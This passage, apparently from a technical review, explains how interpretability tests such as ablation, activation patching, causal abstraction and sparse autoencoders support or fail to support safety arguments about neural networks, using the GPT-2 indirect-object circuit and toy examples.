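Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the direction along which the probe separates the two groups, and $\tilde{h}$ is what remains of $h$ after the removal. If $h=(3,4)$ and $w=(1,0)$, then $\tilde{h}=(0,4)$. The network then computes its predictions from $\tilde{h}$. If its pneumonia predictions change, the removed information probably contributed to them. However, Barez and colleagues warn that removal is often imperfect and can damage other information. If the predictions stay the same, the network may still be using a second copy of the information elsewhere.

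### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers more often intervene on a whole component, such as an attention head, which moves information between word positions in a language model. Ablation replaces a component's activation to delete its contribution. The simplest replacement is zero, but that value is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activation over a set of reference inputs, which removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever they share. If the next word is a name in every reference sentence, mean ablation deletes a head's information about which name it is but keeps the information that it is a name.

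In activation patching, the replacement comes from the model's own run on a different input. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. A convenient measure of the behaviour is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The test has three steps, here with invented numbers:

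1. Run the model on the clean sentence and save its activations. The logit difference is 3.5.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer is "John". The difference is −1.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with its saved value from the clean run. The difference is now 2.6.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the normalised recovery as

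$$\Delta=\frac{g_{\text{patch}}-g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corr}}}=\frac{2.6-(-1)}{3.5-(-1)}=\frac{3.6}{4.5}=0.8$$

where each $g$ is the logit difference in one of the runs. The patch recovers 80% of the gap between the corrupted and the clean behaviour. The formula breaks down when that gap is small. With a clean score of 0.6, a corrupted score of 0.5 and a patched score of 0.9, the recovery would be 4. Asiaee cuts such values off at 0 and 1, which keeps the averages stable but hides the overshoot.

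A recovery of 0.8 does not mean that the component is responsible for 80% of the behaviour. In the earlier example, the model outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1. If a separate component carries each input, restoring either component in a corrupted run recovers the full output, so both have a recovery of 1. Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, makes each component look unimportant, because corrupting only one does not change the output. A safety argument that a component is enough to produce a behaviour needs the first kind of patching, and an argument that the model depends on the component needs the second.

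Patching partly avoids the problem with greying out the lungs in an X-ray, because each patched value is one the component produces on some input. But combining values from two runs can still create a mixture that never occurs naturally.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used these interventions to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. On sentences generated from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

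Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of a network's components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. To find it, they worked backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what an attention head sends along selected routes only. The circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared and pass on its position. A second group uses this signal to direct the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from "John", and these heads copy the remaining name to the output.

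Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit, including faithfulness, which compares the average logit difference of the full model, $F(M)$, with that of the circuit, $F(C)$. To measure $F(C)$, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing its output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names and so have no right answer. $F(C)$ was 0.46 lower than $F(M)$, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

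They had a good reason not to stop there. When they knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. An engineer who saw only this result might conclude that the Name Mover Heads do nothing. A circuit that leaves out the backups can also be faithful, just as one half of the either-or model can produce the output alone. The second test, completeness, is meant to catch such omissions. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

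$$\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert$$

where $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without those heads and $M\setminus K$ is the full model without them. In the either-or model, let both $C$ and $K$ be the first half. The circuit without $K$ is empty and fails, while the model without $K$ still works, so the score is large and shows that something is missing.

There are far too many sets to try them all. The scores were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but the circuit fails the hardest version of this test, in which a search adds heads one by one to maximize the score. That search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

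The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head $v$, the researchers looked for a set $K$ of other heads whose removal makes $v$ matter, and measured $\lvert F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\rvert$. Every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

Faithfulness alone establishes little, as a comparison with a cruder circuit shows. The cruder circuit left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer, yet the gap between it and the model was only 0.1, smaller than for the full circuit. Knocking out random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete, but in the targeted search the two circuits did about equally badly.

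The 87% also depends on components that the explanation does not cover. The researchers left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, running throughout. They found that the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out. The figure is therefore evidence about which attention heads matter when the network's other components are left running.

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as the explanation claims, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Developers who want to foresee errors need this kind of evidence, though the researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

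### Testing what each component does

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the right components are in it. An explanation usually also includes claims about what each component computes. To test these claims, researchers write them as a small causal model, a diagram of variables, each calculated from earlier ones, and match every variable to some of the network's activations. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

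Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrate this with addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers as children do at school, with a variable that records whether to carry a one. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. In an interchange intervention, the researchers run 17 + 25 but set the carry to its value from 30 + 47. The causal model now gives 32 instead of 42. They then make the matching swap inside the network. If it also answers 32, that is one piece of evidence for the hypothesis. The overall score is the share of such tests in which the two agree:

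$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow c}(b)=\mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test pairs, $b$ is the input that the researchers run, and $c$ is the input that supplies the swapped value. $\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow c}$ is the causal model with its variable $X$ set to the value from $c$, and $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow c}$ is the network with the matching activations $\Pi$ set to their values from $c$. The bracket equals 1 when the causal model and the network agree and 0 otherwise.

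Such swaps can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outputs on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is the fourth option, D. A second question labels its options P, Q, R and S, and the correct answer is the second option, Q. If the activations swapped from the second question into the first hold the answer's position, the model should output "B", but if they hold its letter, the model should output "Q". In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, swapping the best match for the position variable produced the output the causal model predicted in 91% of tests.

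The carry variable did much worse. The best match for it in the same model reached only 65%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that their methods can't find. So a failed test rules out only one pairing of a variable with a set of activations. A passed test needs care as well. On the multiple-choice questions, swapping a layer's entire list of activations matched the answer letter perfectly in the best layer, but such a swap moves everything in the list, whatever it stands for. For that reason some of the benchmark's tasks include swaps that should leave the output alone. In one that separates a city's continent from its country and language, the whole-list swap scored 62% for the continent in the best layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, against 85% for a method trained to find the relevant directions. (With a complicated enough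 matching rule, even a randomly initialised network can pass for a given causal model.)

The benchmark discards every example that the model gets wrong, so its scores only reflect how models reach correct answers. A safety case about dangerous errors can't rely on these scores without new tests on those errors.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2022, tests an explanation by swapping everything that should make no difference if the explanation is right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example of a component that supposedly detects whether the input is even. Researchers replace its activation with its activation on a different even input, chosen at random. If the output changes, the component must be passing on something besides evenness. The method makes such replacements both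 inside and outside the circuit, and it treats each route from input to output separately. This makes the test very demanding, but running it in full is often impractical because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind. According to their explanation, the heads that detect the repetition pass on the position of the repeated name. Swapping in outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the heads that receive the signal, while outputs with an altered position had at least 88% of that effect.

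### Scores that depend on the test

All these interventions leave the tester many choices. Miller and colleagues list six for circuits, including the type of component to ablate, the replacement value and the word positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Then they took the indirect-object circuit, left it as it was, and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Change in the faithfulness score |
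|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads, not whole heads | substantially higher |
| Use activations from another sentence, not an average | lower |
| Ablate at every word position, not just those outside the circuit | lower |
| Compute the average activation from more sentences | higher |
| Average the percentages, not the logit differences | substantially higher |

The original score was 87%. When the researchers ablated connections at the specified positions, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Wang and colleagues had not run this test, although it best fitted their description of the circuit as a set of connections at particular positions.

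Some of this variation arises because different types of ablation test different claims, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do. With zero ablation, a circuit has to include the components that make the model output a name at all, because zeros delete that information too, while with mean ablation it needs only the components that choose between the names. Miller and colleagues confirm this on a tiny model whose correct circuit they could check exactly, because its algorithm had been compiled directly into the weights. One connection in the model carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Patching from another input preserves this information, so the circuit doesn't need the connection, but zero ablation destroys it, so the connection becomes essential. Three search algorithms had appeared to fail on this model, but all three found the correct circuit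 once the researchers defined "correct" with the same type of ablation that the algorithms used.

Other differences are harder to defend in this way. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%, although the claim about the mechanism is the same. The circuit that Miller and colleagues tested matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Even with one method fixed, they found that scores for the middle half of the sentences could span as much as 50 percentage points, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

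### Towards a common test

Mueller and colleagues tried to make scores comparable by settling these choices in advance. Their benchmark fixes the corrupted version of every input, and they keep a private test set, which for the indirect-object task contains names and objects that the public data lacks. They also split faithfulness in two. With $f(C_k)$ as the normalised score of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the model's connections, they define

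$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR and CMD are both estimated in practice from ten circuit sizes. A high CPR means the method finds components that help with the task. A low CMD means the circuits behave like the model, including any parts that hurt its performance. A safety argument about everything that affects a behaviour needs a low CMD, since CPR rises when a circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain.

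On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, where lower is better. One search method scored 0.03 when it searched with patched activations and 0.29 when it searched with averaged ones. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because the benchmark also scores circuits by patching. Researchers can use a shared benchmark to compare methods, but it can't show that patching is the right choice for a given safety case. Results were also worse on harder material. The best CMD for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in the study, was 0.01 on the indirect-object task and 0.18 on difficult school science questions.

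Half of each integral's range covers circuits with more than half of the model's connections, which are too large to explain much. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) gives small circuits more weight. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports the results of several types of ablation side by side instead of using a single standard test, on the grounds that the choice of ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods. This is probably better for a safety case, because a reviewer can see at once whether a conclusion depends on one type of ablation.

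### What a safety argument has to specify

The main result for the indirect-object circuit comes from a test on sentences from 15 templates. The test replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output over three-name versions of the same template, and GPT-2 small kept 87% of its average logit difference between two names. This result is much narrower than the claim "this is how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects". A safety argument has to state the behaviour, input distribution, intervention and score just as explicitly.

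The behaviour measured in a test can differ from the behaviour that matters for safety. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traces how language models refuse harmful requests. In some of its experiments, the researchers erase an internal signal associated with refusal throughout the model, then score a circuit by how far it restores that signal. The paper calls this a "reconstruction circuit" and does not assume that the signal normally arises this way. A developer who used the circuit to argue that a chatbot will refuse harmful requests would need further evidence connecting the signal to the chatbot's replies.

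The input distribution matters because a model may handle similar inputs by different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four standard tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that worked in both directions. In one task, a model reads a list of which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Mixing the data doesn't solve the problem. From an equal mixture of box questions and additions, the search produced one circuit that scored 0.70 on the box questions and 0.92 on the additions, although a circuit found on either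 task alone failed on the other. Rai and colleagues conclude that a high score does not show that the model uses a single mechanism.

To specify an intervention, testers state the replacement value, the components, the positions, the direction of the patch, and how they sample the interventions. Asiaee gives the example of swapping each variable of an explanation with probability 0.1 or 0.5. Swapping with probability 0.5 is a much more severe test, so a high score at 0.1 doesn't support a claim about 0.5. He also supplies confidence intervals for such average scores. Retesting the same components in several ways is a useful check. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this with fixed sets of heads, removing them and patching them in both directions.

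The score needs a formula, because researchers use the same names for different quantities. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), "completeness" is the performance that remains after ablating the circuit itself, which is a single measurement and not Wang and colleagues' search over many sets. It also needs a counterpart that measures dependence. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports both. In the notation of the recovery formula, they are

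$$F=\frac{g_{\text{only}}-g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corr}}}\qquad\quad N=\frac{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{without}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corr}}}$$

Here $g_{\text{only}}$ is the score when only the circuit is intact, and $g_{\text{without}}$ is the score when only the circuit is removed. Suppose both scores are 3.05, with the same clean score of 3.5 and corrupted score of −1 as before. Then $F$ is 0.9 and $N$ is 0.1, so the circuit can produce the behaviour but the model hardly depends on it. A high $F$ may be what the developers want if the circuit is a safety mechanism, but they need a high $N$ if they plan to remove a dangerous behaviour by deleting the circuit.

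Both scores should come with a comparison to random circuits of the same size, but that comparison is easy to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets. The spread of scores across individual inputs is more informative. A circuit can average 87% and still disagree completely with the model on a few inputs, and a claim about rare failures depends on those inputs.

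## When several different explanations pass the same test

A high fidelity score shows that an explanation fits a model well, but other explanations may fit equally well. Drawing on Lakkaraju and Bastani's work, Ward and Habli list three faults that post-hoc methods can have even when their measured fidelity is high. The methods do not capture causal relationships, give no basis for choosing between very different explanations of equally high fidelity, and can produce greatly different explanations when the input changes slightly.

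The surrogate model that used postcode in place of ethnicity illustrates the faults of causality and choice, since a regulator can't determine from its fidelity on past applicants which of the two features causes the refusals. In this case the regulator can easily find out by changing one feature, holding the other fixed and running the lending model again.

Instability is harder to interpret. Suppose a model's risk score is the larger of two readings, and the explanation is the gradient of that score. A patient's readings are 0.71 and 0.70, so the explanation attributes the score entirely to the first. A minute later the readings are 0.70 and 0.71, and the explanation attributes the score entirely to the second, although the score is still 0.71. Each explanation is faithful for its own input, but the broader claim that the model relies on the first reading for patients like this one is false.

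Instability can also come from the explanation method itself. LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same message can give different weights. Testers can check for this by rerunning the method on an unchanged input. If the explanation changes, the method is at least partly responsible.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

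There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the two inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either case.

The researchers first ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates whose values always matched the activations, and found 45,543, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, the kind of swap used to test for a carry variable in addition. Both algorithms got perfect scores, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

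Another of their XOR networks shows why so many readings are possible. One neuron's activation is highest when exactly one input is 1, lower when both are 0, and lowest when both are 1. Reading the neuron as a logic gate requires choosing a cut-off between "off" and "on". With a low cut-off it computes "not both", and with a higher one it computes XOR, the network's final answer. Some readings differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values it never receives, so ordinary inputs cannot distinguish them.

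Several explanations met each criterion, whether it was zero circuit error, gates that match the activations or perfect interchange accuracy, and preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm into the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its small final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

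These totals somewhat overstate the problem, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection, and many such differences would not matter to a safety argument. The totals also come from toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show why. Results from GPT-2 small give their position some support. Wang and colleagues' cruder circuit for the indirect-object task came closer to the model's average performance than their full circuit did.

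### A map that can match anything

An interchange intervention needs a rule that locates a variable among a layer's activations. The simplest rule picks out certain neurons. Researchers more often use a linear map, which in effect rotates the activations before picking out some of the resulting numbers. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map $\phi$, and the swap then becomes

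$$\tilde h=\phi^{-1}\big([\phi(h_c)]_X,\ [\phi(h_b)]_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Here $h_b$ is the list of activations for the input the researchers run, and $h_c$ is the list for the input that supplies the new value. The subscript $X$ marks the transformed numbers that are supposed to hold the variable, and "rest" marks the others. The map $\phi^{-1}$ turns the mixture back into ordinary activations $\tilde h$.

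Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ may be as complicated as one likes, then any algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
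- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A complicated enough map can pass the test by doing the algorithm's computation itself. Take the swap that moves the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, which should change the answer from 42 to 32. Since no layer loses information, the map can identify both sums from their activations, compute the new answer, and supply activations that make the network output 32. The test therefore succeeds whether or not the network has a carry variable.

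The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly lose no information if rounding is ignored. They concede that some networks may be unable to produce certain outputs. The assumption that the network solves the task seems to offer some protection, but high scores were possible without it.

One set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, and the indirect-object task. The algorithm tested checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a non-linear map, it perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size, although they had learned nothing. On a simpler task with a small network, certain variables seemed easy to find in early layers and hard to find in the third when the maps were linear. Non-linear maps removed that difference, but even an untrained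 network scored over 80% with them.

A map that exists in theory may still be hard to find. One algorithm for the simpler task stayed at around 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. More importantly, a map trained on sentences with one set of names failed when tested on sentences with another. The proof doesn't cover inputs other than those used to build the map.

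Sutter and colleagues advise restricting the map. Developers who have reason to believe that a model stores the relevant features linearly can allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which gives this advice some support. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify a preference for linear maps, and the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. There is also strong evidence that models store some features non-linearly, which a linear map could miss.

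A safety case that depends on a learned map should therefore include the type of map, its score on kinds of input absent from its training data, and the score the same procedure gets on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the map's score is not evidence of anything the model has learned.

### Steering a model along a path it does not normally use

Even a linear map with a good score can point to the wrong part of a network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that has three internal numbers. For an input $x$, these numbers are $h=(x,0,x)$, and the output is $0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$. The input affects the output only through $h_3$. $h_1$ is disconnected because its weight is 0. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is always 0, so it is dormant.

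To patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1, researchers change only the part of the activations that lies along $v$:

$$\tilde h=h+\big(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h\big)\,v$$

where $h'$ comes from the other input. Let the network run on $x=1$, so that $h=(1,0,1)$, and patch from $x'=5$, where $h'=(5,0,5)$. Patching along $h_3$ gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Now choose $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the disconnected number with the dormant one. The patched activations are $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\cdot2+1=5$ again. The disconnected number tells the two inputs apart, and the patch carries that difference into the dormant number, which then changes the output. By its effect alone, this direction looks exactly as good as the one that the network uses.

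Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report finding it in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, to make the model give the wrong name. Training on the model's outputs, they found one direction in the eighth MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They then repeated each patch without the disconnected part of the direction.

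| Patch | Fall in the logit difference | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect, while the MLP direction loses most of it. Patching the whole MLP layer also does not help, which would be odd if the layer supplied the position of the names. Disconnected directions are easy to find in such a layer because it compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, leaving at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on the rest of the model.

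In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" because they see these effects as simply facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that the test rejects good explanations. In the three-number network, the correct direction $(0,0,1)$ splits into a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. They calculate that patching along the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the correct direction fails the test.

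That figure depends on scaling. The patching formula needs a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output to 5, so the correct direction passes (Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the failure worse). But $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ then passes too, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same remainder. Without rescaling, both directions fail. The test can't distinguish them in this network with or without rescaling, so that part of the objection holds. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction in the toy network artificial, because rotating the coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that a similar rotation in a real model would have to mix numbers from different components.

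The dispute over GPT-2 small is largely about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues reproduced the result but concluded that the patch had found nothing, because it changes only 4% of answers. They note that a fall of about 50% in the logit difference could mean that a probability moved from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three components with this much effect would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual knowledge, for training each direction on a single pair of facts and never testing it on others.

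Both groups nevertheless agree that this MLP layer is not where GPT-2 small gets the position of the names, which matters more for a safety argument than the label. A successful patch along a learned direction shows that developers can steer the model that way. To claim that the model normally uses the direction, they also need to patch the whole component, remove any disconnected part of the direction, and check that the rest of the direction varies on ordinary inputs.

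### An audit of unstated assumptions

Each of these problems involves an assumption that must hold for a test result to support a causal claim. Econometricians call them identification assumptions and expect authors to state them. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every causal route, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the score captures the behaviour in question.

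They checked whether ten interpretability papers stated their identification assumptions. None had a section on them, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions behind it, and three more did so in part. The other two separated the score from the assumptions. Both were critiques of existing methods, and one was by Makelov and colleagues.

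This is weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Even in a random sample, finding no dedicated section on assumptions in ten papers would be compatible with a true rate of about one in four. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no such section, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, which can't show whether a paper has one. The coders also agreed poorly on how far the papers disclosed assumptions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu also criticise Wang and colleagues for not engaging with Makelov and colleagues' concern, which was published about a year after Wang and colleagues' work.

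The proposal does not depend on the counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what changes if the assumptions fail. Safety cases written in Goal Structuring Notation can already record this in context boxes.

### Relying on what the surviving explanations share

A safety argument may not need a single true explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. Developers could go further and rely only on the claims shared by every explanation that passes the test.

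Suppose the mark in the corner of the X-rays now comes from a ward that screens healthy people before routine surgery, and none of the test scans from that ward showed pneumonia. Two explanations of the pneumonia model fit every test scan. According to explanation A, the model reports pneumonia when it detects disease in the lungs. According to explanation B, it does so only when it detects disease and doesn't detect the mark.

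| Disease | Mark | In the test data | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | no report | no report |
| no | yes | yes | no report | no report |
| yes | no | yes | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| yes | yes | no | pneumonia | no report |

Both explanations support the claim that the model won't report pneumonia when it detects no disease, so if the hospital needs only that claim, it doesn't have to know which explanation is right. It does have to know if it needs to claim that the model won't fail to report disease it has detected, because under explanation B the model would clear a patient from the screening ward who has pneumonia. The explanations predict different results for such a patient, and the tests didn't include one.

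Once someone has written down both explanations, deciding between them is easy. The engineers can add the mark to scans that show pneumonia and see whether the model still reports the pneumonia. A good way to choose the next test is therefore to look for a rival explanation that fits the same evidence but predicts harm.

However, developers can compare only the explanations they have thought of. Méloux and colleagues could list every explanation that passed because their networks had a handful of neurons, and nobody can do that for a large language model. Two or three known explanations may agree with each other but disagree with one that no one has proposed. The pragmatic reply is safest for inputs like those already tested, but there the test results alone support much of the claim, and it is weakest for untested inputs, which are the main reason for wanting an explanation.

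## Replacement models and what they leave out

A large network's computation has too many steps for a person to follow, so researchers often build a simpler model that imitates the network and study that instead. This replacement model may be a decision tree trained on the decisions of a bank's lending model, or a rewritten version of a language model's internal layers. Findings about the replacement may not hold for the model in use, so a safety argument needs further evidence that they do.

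### A decision tree in place of a black box

To make the simplest kind, an engineer runs the lending model on 10,000 past applications, records its decisions and trains a decision tree to predict them. The tree's fidelity is the share of applications on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i)=f(x_i)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the lending model, $g$ is the tree, and the bracket equals 1 when they give the same decision on application $x_i$ and 0 otherwise.

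Suppose a decision tree built to imitate a model agrees with it on 96% of 10,000 applicants. If the model approves 95% of them, a tree that approves everyone would agree with it 95% of the time. The 400 disagreements could also all fall among the model's 500 refusals, in which case the tree reproduces only 100 of them. An engineer who uses the tree should therefore report its fidelity on refusals separately.

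A tree like this copies only the relation between inputs and outputs. None of its parts correspond to the network's layers, so nobody can compare the two step by step. Replacement models for language models are designed to imitate the internal activations as well.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this by rewriting a list of activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form:

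$$a=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)\qquad\quad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$x$ is the original list of activations, and $a$ is a much longer list of feature activations. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the entries in $a$ to zero, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest values. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the remaining features. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, usually with a penalty or a limit on the number of active features. People interpret each feature after training, mostly by reading texts that activate it.

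A common measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\sum_x\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. If the average is $(0,0)$ and the autoencoder turns $(3,4)$ into $(3,3)$, the squared error is 1 out of 25, so that input adds 1 to the numerator and 25 to the denominator.

Allowing more active features reduces the error but makes the explanation longer. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the residual error for Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, fell from 0.28 with 32 active features to 0.22 with 128. The paper treats residuals of this size as small, which may be reasonable for its general claim that such representations are sparse, but they may be too large to ignore in a safety argument.

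Another measure is how well the model performs when researchers put the reconstruction back in place of the original activations. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, defines it as

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

Each $H$ is the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next word. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace them. With losses of 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0 respectively, the score is $(3.4-11)/(3-11)=0.95$.

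A score of 95% sounds better than it is, since the baseline is very low: replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros can wreck a model. In this example the loss rises by 0.4, so the probability of the right next word typically falls by a third. The average can also hide rare failures. If the reconstruction were perfect except on one word in 10,000, where it did as much damage as the zeros, the loss recovered would be 99.99%. A dangerous behaviour might depend on exactly those words, and only a bound on the worst-case gap would rule out such failures.

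A lower error doesn't by itself make one autoencoder's features better than another's, because a larger dictionary can reach a lower error more easily, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out. *SAEBench* calls the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with partly random, untrained components scored only modestly worse than fully trained ones on measures of this kind.

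### Transcoders and attribution graphs

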